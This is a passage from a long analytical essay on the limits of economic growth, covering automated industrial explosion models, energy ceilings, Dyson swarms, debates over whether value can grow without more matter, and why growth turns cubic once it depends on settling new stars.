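The calculation so far assumes that technology never changes, so the growth rate stays constant. Improvements would raise it, and the first ones need no new science, because today's factories use methods suited to expensive human workers. In part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder removes offices, drivers' cabs and other things machines wouldn't need from his model, and lets factories use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. He also brings back older methods, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which needed far more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne of steel. That makes it the better choice when labour is almost free. With these changes, the economy doubles in four to eight months.

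Delays matter more as growth gets faster. In a one-industry economy where equipment produces a times its own value each year, and new equipment comes into use after a delay of τ years, the growth rate g satisfies

g = ae^(−gτ).

With a six-month delay and *a* = 2, the growth rate is 1.1 per year. Quadrupling *a* to 8 only about doubles the growth rate, to 2.4, because equipment still under construction produces nothing.

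New inventions could make growth accelerate. Suppose output doubles, and spending on equipment and research doubles with it. If the extra equipment then raises output by α doublings and the extra research raises productivity by r doublings, each doubling of output leads to α + r more. Growth is faster than exponential if α + r is above 1. If it is below 1, growth from this loop fades unless something else, such as a growing population, keeps it going.

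When people do the work, doubling the equipment gives much less than double the output, so α is well below 1. If α and r are both one-third, each doubling leads to only two-thirds of another, and growth fades. If machines do all the work, α is 1. Growth is then steady if research adds nothing, as in Binder's model, and accelerates if research adds anything. This holds only if the economy can make all its own inputs, so a shortage of land, ore or time would bring α back below 1.

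The acceleration must also end when technology nears its physical limits, and energy is one such limit. If a solar panel takes ten days to generate the energy used to make it, an economy that runs on those panels can't grow faster than 10% a day, which means doubling in about a week. Today's panels take about a year to generate that energy. In part 4, Binder describes a system of very thin panels that would last only one year, with batteries and 1,000-kilometre power lines, and estimates that it would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. After including the factories and the time needed to move materials, he estimates that energy production could double in ten days to a month.

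That is close to Hanson's extrapolation, but it is only an upper bound for one industry. Nobody has built such a system at scale, and the bound doesn't show that robots and chip factories could reproduce as quickly. The one-year estimate is much better supported because it relies on production methods that factories have already used.

### Tasks that still need people

Many economists expect much slower growth because some tasks might remain hard to automate. The economists Jones and Tonetti call these tasks "weak links". If a product needs every one of its parts, making one part very cheaply doesn't help much when people still make another part slowly. In their model, fitted to historical data, automation accelerates growth, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would be without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060.

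Binder replies in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that if people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone could move to that task and output could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. He expects machines to learn the remaining tasks by then. The example is right, but growth beyond twentyfold, which is only a little over four doublings, depends on that expectation. If machines never learned those tasks, growth would slow to the rate at which people got better at them.

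The two sides also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti calculate total economic output, while Binder counts physical production without converting it into money. If machines made goods in huge quantities, the prices of those goods would collapse, and people might spend most of their money on services that only humans could provide. Statisticians could then report modest growth while the number of factories doubled every year. A civilisation's energy use depends on its factories, so Binder's measure is more useful for estimating when that use would reach the Sun's output. He adds that for industry to grow this fast, machines need to replace only builders, miners, machinists and assembly workers, not doctors or babysitters.

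It is less clear who would want so much production. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is three or four doublings. After that, growth would need another motive. He points to competition between states, since a country that stopped growing could soon face a rival with far more weapons. This might drive several more doublings, but states could also agree to stop, and we can't predict which they would choose from the input-output data. The blogger Vasco Grilo, in a note accompanying *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), writes that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right. The calculations make it hard to argue that equipment shortages would keep growth at 3% a year if machines could do all the work,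 but they don't show that machines will do all the work or that people will let them.

### How long until the Sun's output

The rule for when waste heat would boil the oceans, about 10 divided by the growth rate, is one case of a formula that works for any ceiling. Nachtrieb and Smith write the time as

t = k/r,

where r is the growth rate and k is the natural logarithm of the ceiling divided by today's energy use. For the Sun's output, k is ln(12 × 10¹⁵/633), or 30.6. The Sun's output is nearly a billion times the energy use that would boil the oceans, yet reaching it takes only about three times as long.

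Energy use would match the Sun's output in 1,020 years at 3% growth and in 204 years at 15%. But 15% is the growth rate of data centres' electricity use alone, and most young industries grow quickly for a while, so the 204-year figure is not a forecast based on current trends. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit if industry moved into space. That is a reason to look carefully at the choice of growth rate, but not to doubt the arithmetic, since anyone can check the formula.

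Binder's estimates are a better reason to consider fast growth. The table adds two of them, both with round-the-clock shifts, to Nachtrieb and Smith's rates. It assumes that energy use grows as fast as output, starting from today's level.

| Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) | Years until the oceans boil | Years until seawater deuterium runs out | Years until use matches the Sun's output |
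|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 1,000 | 1,900 | 3,060 |
| 0.03 | 23 | 333 | 680 | 1,020 |
| 0.15 | 4.6 | 67 | 150 | 204 |
| 0.32 (some output consumed) | 2.2 | 31 | 71 | 96 |
| 0.59 (everything reinvested) | 1.2 | 17 | 40 | 52 |

Nachtrieb and Smith's simulation doesn't account for when heat from fusion would boil the oceans. It has solar panels covering the Earth by about 2100 and fusion plants expanding until the deuterium runs out in 2200. But by their own heat calculation, the growing fusion plants would boil the oceans within about a decade of 2100.

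Solar power on the ground wouldn't postpone the problem for long. Binder estimates that covering all the world's land with his thin panels would provide about 6,000 trillion watts, roughly 300 times today's energy use. At his faster growth rate, energy use would reach that level in about ten years, after a little over eight doublings. An economy growing this quickly would have to either stop growing or move most of its industry into space within a few decades.

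### Building a Dyson swarm

In 1960, Freeman Dyson described surrounding a star with collectors. A solid shell would be unstable and no known material could hold it up, so a Dyson swarm would consist of separate collectors, each in its own orbit. They could use the power where they are, or send it elsewhere as laser light or microwaves.

At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a complete swarm would have an area of about 2.8 × 10²³ square metres, some 550 million times the surface of the Earth. If each square metre weighed one kilogram, the swarm would weigh slightly less than Mercury. A swarm closer to the Sun would need less material, because the same light is spread over a smaller area. At 40% of the Earth's distance, it would need a sixth as much.

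The collectors could supply the energy needed to take a planet apart. Lifting all of Mercury's material against its own gravity would take at least 2 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives off in about 80 minutes. A one-kilogram collector that turned a fifth of the light at the Earth's distance into power would produce its share of that energy in about six hours. Refining the rock and making the collectors would increase the total energy needed, perhaps by a large factor.

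Heat isn't an obstacle either. A thin black sheet that faces the Sun at the Earth's distance and radiates from both sides settles at about 58°C. Adding more sheets doesn't make each one hotter as long as they don't block one another from radiating into empty space.

Travel between planets would slow growth, but less than one might expect. A delay of three years still allows growth of about 0.48 per year, or a doubling every year and a half, in the equation for delays above with a equal to 2. These calculations don't show that anyone could build such a swarm. Nobody has mined another planet or built a factory that can copy itself without human help, and Binder's data describe factories on Earth, which have air, water and nearby supplies of everything they need.

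Hanson counts nine doublings of the foraging economy before farming replaced it, seven of the farming economy, and about ten of the industrial economy so far. If a single growth regime lasted through the 44 doublings needed to reach the Sun's output, it would double the economy more times than those three regimes combined.

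## The view that value can grow without more matter

An economy that used all of the Sun's light could not get more energy until it reached other stars. Its output might still grow, because output measures what people will pay for goods, and people might keep finding better uses for the same energy and matter. Some economists see no end to this kind of growth. Critics reply that growing this way at today's rate for even ten thousand more years would lead to absurd results.

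### Recipes and virtual goods

In *The Deep Structure of Economic Growth*, the economist Paul Romer compares production to cooking. An economy that only cooked more of the same dishes would run out of ingredients and be overwhelmed by waste. Growth comes from better recipes, which get more value out of each unit of raw material. One of his examples is a redesigned paper cup that lets a coffee shop use the same lid for two sizes. Romer thinks every generation has underestimated how many such ideas remain, and that these ideas make unlimited growth possible in a world with finite resources.

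Romer illustrates how many combinations are possible in an encyclopedia article, Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth*. Suppose chemists choose four elements out of about a hundred and mix them in whole-number proportions between 1 and 10. Romer counts 330 billion recipes, which would take nearly a million years to test at a thousand a day. (He counts every set of four elements 24 times, once for each possible order. Counting each set once gives 13 billion recipes and about 37,000 years.) More elements, different temperatures and complex molecules would add vastly more recipes.

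But most of these recipes may be worthless. When Romer presented such calculations at a seminar, the economist George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". Charles Jones works out what this does to growth in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022). Suppose researchers have tested K recipes and use only the best one, whose productivity is Z. The chance that the next recipe beats it is about 1/K. If good recipes thin out exponentially, so that the chance of beating any productivity x is e^(−θx) for some constant θ, then

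Z ≈ (ln K)/θ.

Doubling productivity then means squaring K, the number of recipes tested. Steady growth is still possible because N ingredients make 2ᴺ combinations. ln K is therefore proportional to N, and productivity grows at the same percentage rate as the number of ingredients.

A huge stock of untried combinations is therefore not enough for endless growth. In Jones's model, the number of ingredients, N, grows exponentially only because the number of researchers does. If the number of researchers levelled off and each kept adding ingredients at a steady pace, productivity would rise by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth would fade. More researchers, whether people or machines, need more matter and energy. They would also have to judge all 2ᴺ recipes somehow, and with only 233 ingredients there are more recipes than atoms in the galaxy. If there is a best possible recipe,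 growth cannot continue beyond it.

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Robin Hanson's, made a bolder case in a 2009 Econlib blog post. Hanson had written that growth at current rates could not last another ten thousand years, because people would eventually learn everything useful about arranging atoms, and the speed of light limits how quickly they can get more atoms. Caplan answered that "Economics is about value, not matter". If people accept vivid virtual goods in place of real ones, he saw no reason why growth of 1% or even 10% a year couldn't continue forever in simulations, with each person ruling a private utopia. He didn't expect computing power to run short, since few people would care whether a simulation was accurate at the microscopic level.

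### Economies per atom

Hanson replied in *Limits To Growth* (2009) by calculating how many people each atom would have to support. An economy that doubled every 15 years would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in 10,000 years. The Milky Way, which holds most of the mass within a million light years, has about 10⁷⁰ atoms. With ten billion people today, each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at the present standard of living. Slower growth only postpones the problem. An economy that doubled once a century would still grow by a factor of 10³⁰¹⁰ in a million years.

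Hanson thinks it is physically impossible to fit that many lives into an atom, so each life would have to become enormously more valuable. He tests this with a gamble. Someone living at subsistence level can either take a guaranteed twentyfold rise in income, to about the world average, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and get 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence income if every die comes up 1. If wellbeing rises with the square root of income, the guaranteed rise is worth √20, or about 4.5, and the gamble is worth 10⁻⁶⁹ × √(10¹⁴⁰), or 10, so this person should roll the dice. Hanson doubts that any human experience could be good enough to justify taking the gamble.

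The result depends heavily on the assumption that wellbeing rises with the square root of income. If it rises with the logarithm instead, the prize is worth only about 108 times as much as the guaranteed rise (322 against 3), and the person would accept a roughly 1% chance of winning, which is an ordinary gamble. A living standard of 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence therefore need not be absurd, but it is also worth much less under the logarithmic assumption.

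Caplan's next example was a universe with one person and one perfect virtual reality machine, in which whatever the person thinks of happens. He asked why we shouldn't call that standard of living infinitely higher than ours. Hanson asked whether someone with an ordinary life would bet half their income on an arbitrarily small chance of using the machine. Another weakness is that the example describes an end to growth, though at a very pleasant level, because a person who already gets everything they think of has nothing better to buy next year.

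Tyler Cowen, another economist, commented that Caplan's example helped Hanson's case, because Hanson would probably argue that virtual people will be the easiest to produce. Computing power that could make one simulated world richer could run more inhabitants instead, and population growth might absorb the gains. Hanson later narrowed his claim in *The Age of Em*, a book on brain emulation quoted in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*. He wrote that virtual worlds could become more detailed without limit, but that creatures similar to humans would gain much less from the extra detail, which leaves open what other kinds of creature might gain.

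Holden Karnofsky repeated the calculation in *This Can't Go On* with 2% annual growth, roughly the recent US rate. After 8,200 years, the economy would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy has at most 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms by his estimate, so each atom would have to support several of today's world economies. His count is deliberately too high because it treats the galaxy's whole mass as hydrogen, while Sandberg and Manheim put ordinary matter at about 6.5% of that mass. The overcount hardly matters, since 2% growth multiplies the economy by ten every 116 years. With a doubling time of 1.2 years, which Binder estimated for an automated economy that reinvests everything, the economy would reach the same size in about 280 years.

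Dividing economic value by the number of atoms can mislead, however. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *This Can't Go On*, one commenter noted that Jeff Bezos had $200 billion and 78 organs, or about $3 billion per organ. That figure sounds ridiculous but is no guide to how rich Bezos can get, because the value comes from how the parts work together. Karnofsky agreed that his comparison was an intuition pump, not an airtight argument.

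Another commenter objected that information is the real constraint, and that a region of space can hold far more bits than atoms. Even if every bit the galaxy could store supported an economy as large as today's, 2% growth would reach the limit in only about 12,400 years. Growth could continue beyond that only if value grew faster than the information that supports it. One participant thought this was plausible, because a digital mind with a million times as much computing power might have much more than a million times the wellbeing, though nobody knows whether it would.

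### Ways that growth could continue

In a sequel, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky describes how the growth could happen. He imagines that someone invents an experience that the market values at 10⁸⁵ in today's dollars, about 10⁷¹ times the world's current annual output. One person having it would make the economy large enough without anyone fitting an economy into a single atom, and a human body has only about 10²⁸ atoms.

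One problem with this view is that the experience would have to be extraordinarily good. A risk-neutral buyer who valued their life at no more than a year of world output would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of having it. If one such buyer for every atom in the galaxy took the gamble, they would probably all die.

Karnofsky also tries to build up the value from experiences people already have. He supposes, very generously, that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year. He then imagines a "perfect year" made entirely of such seconds, and gives one to every atom in the galaxy. Growth of 2% a year would reach that total in about 9,000 years. He says 9,150 because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year. After another 1,200 years of growth, each atom's year would have to be some 20 billion times better than perfect.

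He concludes that humans in human bodies couldn't support such an economy. People would have to learn what makes experiences valuable and redesign minds to have more of it. But a civilisation that understood this would probably use the knowledge straight away, so value would rise quickly towards its limit and then level off, rather than grow by 2% a year for ten thousand years. This is a better argument than the atom count because it works wherever the limit is. It does assume that the understanding arrives fairly quickly, whereas Romer would expect each discovery to lead to more.

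Slower growth is easier to defend. *This Can Go On, pt. 1* describes a "simmer scenario" in which the economy grows by 0.2–0.5% a year for the 25,000 years it would take to reach the nearest other galaxy. By the essay's calculation, growth could average just over 0.5% if the limit is one world economy per atom, or 0.26% if each world economy needs as many atoms as a human body. These figures match the 10⁵⁷ atoms in the solar system. The galaxy's 10⁷⁰ atoms would raise them to about 0.64% and 0.39%, although settlers couldn't reach the whole galaxy in 25,000 years. An economy growing by 0.2% a year would still double every 350 years, so life could keep changing greatly after growth at today's rate had ended.

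Sandberg and Manheim find similar limits for the next 100,000 years. They imagine turning the galaxy's whole mass into people at once, at 70 kilograms each, ignoring the need for food or air. If each person produced $1 million a year, humanity's average return on everything it could invest today would be 0.08% a year. If each produced 10¹⁰⁰ dollars a year, the return would still be only 0.3%. These averages leave the timing of growth largely open. An economy that grew by 2% a year for 8,000 years and then stopped growing for 92,000 would average about 0.16%.

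### Whether value has an upper limit

Economic output is only one kind of value, and Sandberg and Manheim argue that every other kind is finite too, because a finite region has only finitely many states to rank. But a ranking doesn't show how much better one state is than another, so growth of 2% a year only makes sense if value is measured on a numerical scale. Gambles can supply one. If someone is barely willing to give up a guaranteed banana for a 1% chance of a holiday, the holiday is worth 100 times as much to them as the banana.

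Some people would refuse any number of bananas in exchange for their life, which seems to make life infinitely valuable. Sandberg and Manheim reply that finite numbers can represent this preference as long as the supply of bananas is finite. Suppose that any amount of good A beats any amount of B, that any amount of B beats any amount of C, and that there can be at most M units of each. Then

U = N_C + (M + 1)N_B + (M + 1)²N_A

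ranks every combination correctly, where N_A, N_B and N_C are the amounts of the three goods. If M is 9, the weights are 1, 10 and 100, and nine units each of B and C (worth 99) cannot outweigh a single unit of A. The paper gives the last weight as M² + 1, which would be 82 and therefore too small, but the correction doesn't affect the argument.

This works when outcomes are certain but not for gambles. Someone who thinks A is infinitely better than B should prefer a one-in-a-million chance of A to a guaranteed B, but the weights above favor the guaranteed B. Sandberg and Manheim answer that probabilities have a minimum useful size, because you shouldn't base decisions on an event so unlikely that no evidence the universe could contain would convince you it had happened. With that minimum, very large but finite weights can replace infinite ones.

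A critic can reject that step. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* presents a theory of rational choice that allows infinite values by using a number system with infinite quantities. The economist Robert Aumann had argued that the value of outcomes must be bounded, but according to the paper, his argument doesn't exclude an infinitely valuable outcome as long as nothing is better than it. So preferences that give some outcomes infinite value can be consistent, even if few people would want to act on them.

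Other critics reject the paper's physics. A reader of *The Upper Limit of Value*, David Manheim's summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated a more than 0.1% chance that physics allows infinities. Any positive chance of infinite value makes the expected value infinite. In the LessWrong discussion of the summary, another critic speculated that value could be infinite if black holes produce new universes that form black holes of their own. Manheim replied that in such cases the whole expected value depends on one unlikely possibility. That is awkward for anyone who always maximises expected value, but it isn't a reason to expect endless growth.

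The same critic also questioned which effects of a decision count. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, argue that the universe is infinite but the number of possible histories is finite, so every possible history happens infinitely many times. On some theories of rational choice, you should decide as if you were choosing for all your exact copies, so even a trivial act like eating a sandwich would have infinite consequences. Sandberg and Manheim count only what a decision causes within the region it can affect. This disagreement is about how to make decisions, so better astronomical observations can't resolve it.

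Even if all of their premises hold, the limit is too distant to matter here. Toby Ord noted in a 2009 comment on Hanson's post that a finite set of values has a largest member, but this doesn't determine how large that member is or how quickly it grows with the volume of space. Sandberg and Manheim estimate that the Milky Way could store at most 10¹³⁴ bits, which allows 2 to the power of 10¹³⁴ states. If each state were worth one unit more than the last, value could grow by 2% a year for more than 10¹³⁵ years. Their argument rules out infinite value but allows far more than another 8,200 years of growth. Any case against those 8,200 years has to rest on what minds can enjoy or want.

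### Output and wellbeing

Measured output could keep growing after further growth had stopped benefiting people much. Statisticians compare each year's goods with the previous year's and multiply the changes together. Thousands of small improvements, each worth paying for at the time, could compound to a factor of 10⁷⁰ without anyone thinking the last year was 10⁷⁰ times better than the first. Karnofsky sets this possibility aside by assuming that 2% growth means 2% more of whatever makes today's output valuable. One reader of his essay expected measured growth to diverge from that value. Once basic goods are cheap and everyone is rich, people might pay enormous sums for trivial services because they have nothing better to spend their money on.

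Economists often assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The table shows a person's wellbeing at higher incomes as a multiple of today's average. It sets wellbeing at subsistence to zero and uses Hanson's figure that the average income is 20 times subsistence.

| Income compared with today | If wellbeing rises in proportion to income | If it rises with the square root | If it rises with the logarithm |
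|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 times | 1,050 | 40 | 3.3 |
| 10⁷⁰ times | 10⁷⁰ | 10³⁵ | 55 |

In the last column, 8,200 years of 2% growth make people about 55 times better off. The multiple depends on the income at which wellbeing is zero, meaning life is only just worth living. If that income were half today's average rather than subsistence, the multiple would be about 230. In both cases, exponential growth in consumption produces only linear growth in wellbeing. With zero at subsistence, a year of 2% growth raises wellbeing by about 0.7% now, but would raise it by only 0.01% by the end of the period.

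This applies to each person. Total wellbeing could also rise if there were more people, but people need matter. At 10²⁸ atoms per body, the galaxy has enough atoms for at most 10⁴² people, about 10³² times today's population. Growth without more matter has to come mainly from better lives, where the logarithm makes each further gain smaller, or from minds that need far fewer atoms than a human body.

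The logarithm might not apply to such minds. It describes people at the incomes they have had so far, and engineers might design minds that keep gaining as their resources grow. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses the idea that the best goods produce far more value per unit of resources than almost all others. If so, switching to those goods could bring an enormous gain, but only once.

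### What would settle the dispute

The two sides mostly mean different things by value. Romer's argument is about market value and requires only that people keep finding better recipes. Caplan's requires the stronger claim that one person's standard of living can rise forever on limited computing power. Hanson and Karnofsky measure value by how much people would risk to get it, and their doubts are mainly about minds like ours. Sandberg and Manheim's argument requires only that the beings who make choices are physical and can affect no more than a finite region. Romer could be right about the next few centuries even if the skeptics are right about the next ten thousand years.

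Part of the disagreement can be tested. Jones finds that the yearly numbers of patents and academic papers have risen substantially. His model predicts this if each new idea is a small improvement and steady growth needs more and more of them. A harder test would be possible if the number of researchers, including AI systems, stopped growing. If productivity still rose by a steady percentage for a century or two, that would be strong evidence for growth from ideas alone. If productivity growth faded, that would suggest that finding better recipes also depends on having more matter and energy to search with.

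Evidence about wellbeing is harder to get, because nobody can yet ask a redesigned mind what it would risk for a better life. People will have to decide for themselves whether a long series of small improvements, each worth what was given up for it at the time, should count as a 10⁷⁰-fold increase in value, because no experiment can settle that question.

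## Why growth becomes cubic once it depends on new stars

An economy that needs more energy than the Sun provides can increase its supply only as fast as it settles new stars, even if people keep finding better uses for each joule.

### The radius at which exponential growth ends

Suppose settlers spread out evenly from the Sun and hold every star within a distance R. The volume of this sphere is (4/3)πR³. If its edge moves outward at speed v, the sphere gains a thin layer of volume 4πR²v each year, so its proportional growth rate is

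4πR²v ÷ (4/3)πR³ = 3v/R.

If stars are evenly spaced, the energy supply grows at the same rate. To keep it growing at a constant rate r, settlers need v = rR/3, which means that the edge has to speed up as the sphere gets bigger. They can manage this only until

R = 3v/r,

where v is now their top speed. At light speed, or one light year per year, R is 150 light years for 2% growth and 20 light years for 15%. After that the edge moves at a constant speed and growth is cubic. After 10,000 years, the rate is down to 0.03% a year.

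An economy that grows faster reaches its limit at a shorter distance. Binder's automated economy, growing at 0.59 per year, would reach its limit at about 5 light years. The only other star system within that distance is Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light years away.

Nachtrieb and Smith turn this radius into a date. They add up the light of all the stars within 3c/r, where c is the speed of light, and calculate when exponential growth would require that much energy:

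t = (1/r) ln[(4π/3)(3c/r)³ℓ/D₀].

Here D₀ is today's energy use and ℓ is the light that stars give off per cubic light year. The answer is about 1,340 years from now at 3% growth and 237 years at 15%.

Their figures imply that each cubic light year contains about 0.004 times the Sun's output. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) uses a lower figure, a count of 0.0023 nearby stars per cubic light year. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with that count, treating every star as equal to the Sun.

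| Growth rate per year | Limiting radius (light years) | Stars inside | Years until use matches the Sun's output | Years until the light-speed limit (Nachtrieb and Smith) | The same, from the star count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 260,000 | 3,060 | 4,360 | 4,310 |
| 0.03 | 100 | 9,600 | 1,020 | 1,340 | 1,330 |
| 0.15 | 20 | 77 | 204 | 237 | 233 |

The two methods nearly agree because the time to reach the limit again depends only on a logarithm. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, but even if the stars gave off only a tenth of the light assumed in the count, 3% growth would reach the limit just 77 years earlier.

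At 3% growth, the 9,600 stars inside the limit allow just 13 more doublings, which add only about 300 years. At 15%, the stars add about 30 years. Nachtrieb and Smith's formula implies that light speed ends exponential growth when the settlers hold only a tiny part of the galaxy. This conflicts with their statement that a civilisation on the scale of the galaxy would gain a few more centuries of growth before light speed stopped it.

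The radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner had already argued in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (1975) that settling other stars could not solve the problem of population growth, even with perfect technology. He thought civilisations would have to expand mentally instead, by exchanging messages. By contrast, the NASA engineer Harry Jones writes in *Future Exponential Economic Growth in Space* that expansion into the galaxy "would allow continuing exponential growth". But his own example of how settlers might cross the galaxy shows that growth would not remain exponential.

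### Why settlement moves more slowly than ships

Settlers probably can't cross the galaxy in one trip. They would travel to a nearby star, build up an economy there and then launch new ships. If each hop covers a distance d at ship speed u, and the settlers pause for a time T before the next launch, the edge of the settled region moves at

v = d/(d/u + T).

If ships travel at a tenth of light speed, a hop of 10 light years takes 100 years. With 400 years of building at each stop, the edge advances 10 light years every 500 years, or 2% of light speed. Faster ships would hardly help, because even at light speed each hop would take 410 years including the building, and the edge would move at 2.4% of light speed.

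At 2% of light speed, growth of 2% a year could last only until R reached 3 light years. That is less than the distance to Alpha Centauri, so exponential growth would end before settlers reached another star. Harry Jones's settlers advance more slowly, covering 10 light years every 1,500 years, because they travel at 1% of light speed and pause for 500 years between trips. He estimates that they would fill the galaxy in 15 million years. The number of settled stars would double about 36 times, but each doubling would take some 400,000 years on average. At the settlers' average speed, even growth of 1.1% a year, the lowest rate he considers, would end within 2 light years of the Sun.

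The length of the pause is mostly guesswork. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, expects competing settlers to launch new ships once growth at their current star starts to slow. If their machines arrived with one megawatt of power and doubled it every 1.2 years, they could use a star like the Sun in about 80 years. That would raise the edge's speed in the example to more than 5% of light speed. This estimate assumes that a small cargo of machines could rebuild an entire industrial economy, which nobody has shown.

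Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues modelled the edge in more detail, using equations and simulations of 10,000 star systems at a time. In their model, the next star is usually closer than the ships' maximum range, so settlers stop more often. In the example above, their formula lowers the speed from 2% to about 1.6% of light speed. Settlement can also stall if the ships' range is too short. If stars stood still, ships would need a range of about 7 light years to cross the galaxy star by star, or more if some systems were unsuitable. With a range of 10 light years, at least 38% of systems would have to be suitable.

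But stars drift past one another at around 30 kilometres per second, which brings new ones into range. Settlers limited to short hops would still spread as their own stars moved. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues calculate that this would carry them across the galaxy in at most 300 million years, however slow their ships were. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* gives a similar estimate of 100 million to a billion years for ships travelling at a ten-thousandth of light speed. Crossing the galaxy without stops at a tenth of light speed would take about a million years, according to Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) in *The Search for Technosignatures*.

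Some older models predicted much slower expansion because they assumed that crowding drives people to leave. In simulations that Eric Jones published in 1978, only well-populated planets sent out ships, and the edge of the settled region moved at 6% of the ships' speed. William Newman and Carl Sagan argued in 1981 that long-lived civilisations must have very low population growth, so they might need longer than the age of the galaxy to fill it. But emigration between stars could hardly relieve crowding at home, so settlers would probably leave for other reasons.

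Settlements may also die out. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues find that if settlements last an average time L, and each can found another every T years while empty stars remain, the share of occupied systems levels off at about 1 − T/L. If L were only twice T, half the systems would be empty. Settlers may therefore leave gaps behind the edge, so the sphere of radius R is an upper limit on what they hold.

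### The shape of the galaxy

The sphere is a good approximation only near the Sun. Most of the galaxy's stars lie in a flat disc, roughly 1,000 light years thick in this region. Once R is well above 500 light years, the sphere extends into nearly empty space above and below the disc, and settlers gain new stars mainly at the outer edge of the settled part of the disc. That part has a volume of about πR²h, where h is the disc's thickness, so growth is quadratic and its rate is 2v/R instead of 3v/R. After 10,000 years at light speed, the rate is 0.02% a year rather than 0.03%.

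Cubic growth inside the galaxy would therefore not last long. An economy that had grown by 2% a year would switch to it at a radius of 150 light years. If its edge moved at light speed, it would outgrow the thickness of the disc about 350 years later. Quadratic growth could last much longer, because the disc is about 87,400 light years across. Growth would speed up for a while when settlers reached the centre of the galaxy, where there are about 0.28 stars per cubic light year, some 120 times as many as around the Sun.

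At light speed, settlers could reach the far side of the disc in about 70,000 years. The next large galaxy, Andromeda, is 2.5 million light years away. Settlers would find little new energy on the way there, apart from a few dwarf galaxies, so growth would almost stop for more than two million years. Hanson expects settlers to slow down before they leave the galaxy, building up resources for the emptier space ahead.

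Growth becomes cubic again over much larger distances. Galaxies form clusters with gaps between them, but these average out across hundreds of millions of light years, so a region ten times as wide contains about a thousand times as many galaxies. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) models self-copying machines on this scale with only three quantities: how often a new expansion begins, how fast it spreads and when the calculation starts. Such a model can leave out the shapes of individual galaxies. Cubic growth would last until the stretching of space put the remaining galaxies out of reach.

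A commenter in *If your civilization expands at a cubic rate through the universe* questions whether the whole sphere should count. If settlers use up the resources at the centre and can't practically bring more in from the edge, the inhabited region is a hollow shell. The volume of a shell of constant thickness grows with the square of time. Inside the flat disc, the shell would be a ring, which grows only in proportion to time. If the edge moved at 2% of light speed and each system lasted 10,000 years, the shell would be 200 light years thick.

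This objection applies to a civilisation that burns its fuel quickly. One that lives on starlight could stay at a star like the Sun for billions of years, long enough to fill the galaxy before the first stars it settled burned out.

### Trade between stars

Distance also makes it harder to treat all the settled stars as one economy. At the light-speed limit, R is 3c/r, so a message from the edge takes 3/r years to reach the centre, which is 100 years at 3% growth and 20 years at 15%. In that time the economy grows by a factor of e³, or about 20, whatever the growth rate. Nobody at the centre could manage investment at the edge with information that old.

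Trade in goods would be slower still. In 1978 the economist Paul Krugman wrote what he called "a serious analysis of a ridiculous subject", later published as Krugman (2010), in *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*. A merchant who sends a cargo to another planet and waits for goods in return gives up the interest the money could have earned at home. Less time passes for a crew travelling close to light speed, but the interest depends on time at home, because that is where the bond would have matured. Even if shipping were free, the price of imports relative to local goods would have to be higher than on the planet that made them by a factor of

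(1 + r)²ᴺ,

where r is now the interest rate and N is the length of a one-way trip in years. A trip to Alpha Centauri at a tenth of light speed takes 43 years. At 3% interest, imports would be about 13 times as expensive relative to local goods.

Krugman also shows that interest rates on the two planets would be equal, so in that sense they would form a single economy. But the proof assumes that investors can forecast prices perfectly over any period, which would be very hard with centuries-old news. If interest rates fell along with growth, however, waiting would add little to the cost of trade. At 0.03% interest, the trip to Alpha Centauri would raise the relative price of imports by only about 3%. The cost of the ship and its fuel would then matter much more than the delay.

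Information is easier to trade than physical goods because it travels at light speed and weighs nothing. *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) describes civilisations that sell information to neighbours within 30 light years. Their stars drift apart, so each civilisation founds a new settlement every 100,000 years to keep a trading partner nearby. If a ship takes 10,000 rocket launches to assemble, this requires an average of one launch per decade. After a billion years, the settlements would nearly fill the galaxy, even though nobody had planned it. The calculation does not specify what information would be worth buying.

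Hanson expects each star to have a largely self-sufficient economy, since neighbouring stars would gain little by developing their resources together. The total economy could then keep growing even while the economies of most stars did not. Once people at a star used all its light, their energy supply would stop growing, and new settlements thousands of light years away would not increase it. A settler's descendants could see fast growth again only by moving to a new star.

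Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, propose holding a galactic civilisation together by moving everyone onto ships that travel near the speed of light, where time passes more slowly. If time slowed by a factor of 10,000, a trip across the whole galaxy would take less than nine years by the passengers' clocks, and friends on other ships would age at a similar rate. Reiss and Feng calculate that the output of a single star could power this. Orbiting close to the black hole at the centre of the galaxy would also slow time, but the human body could tolerate a slowdown of only about 100 times there.

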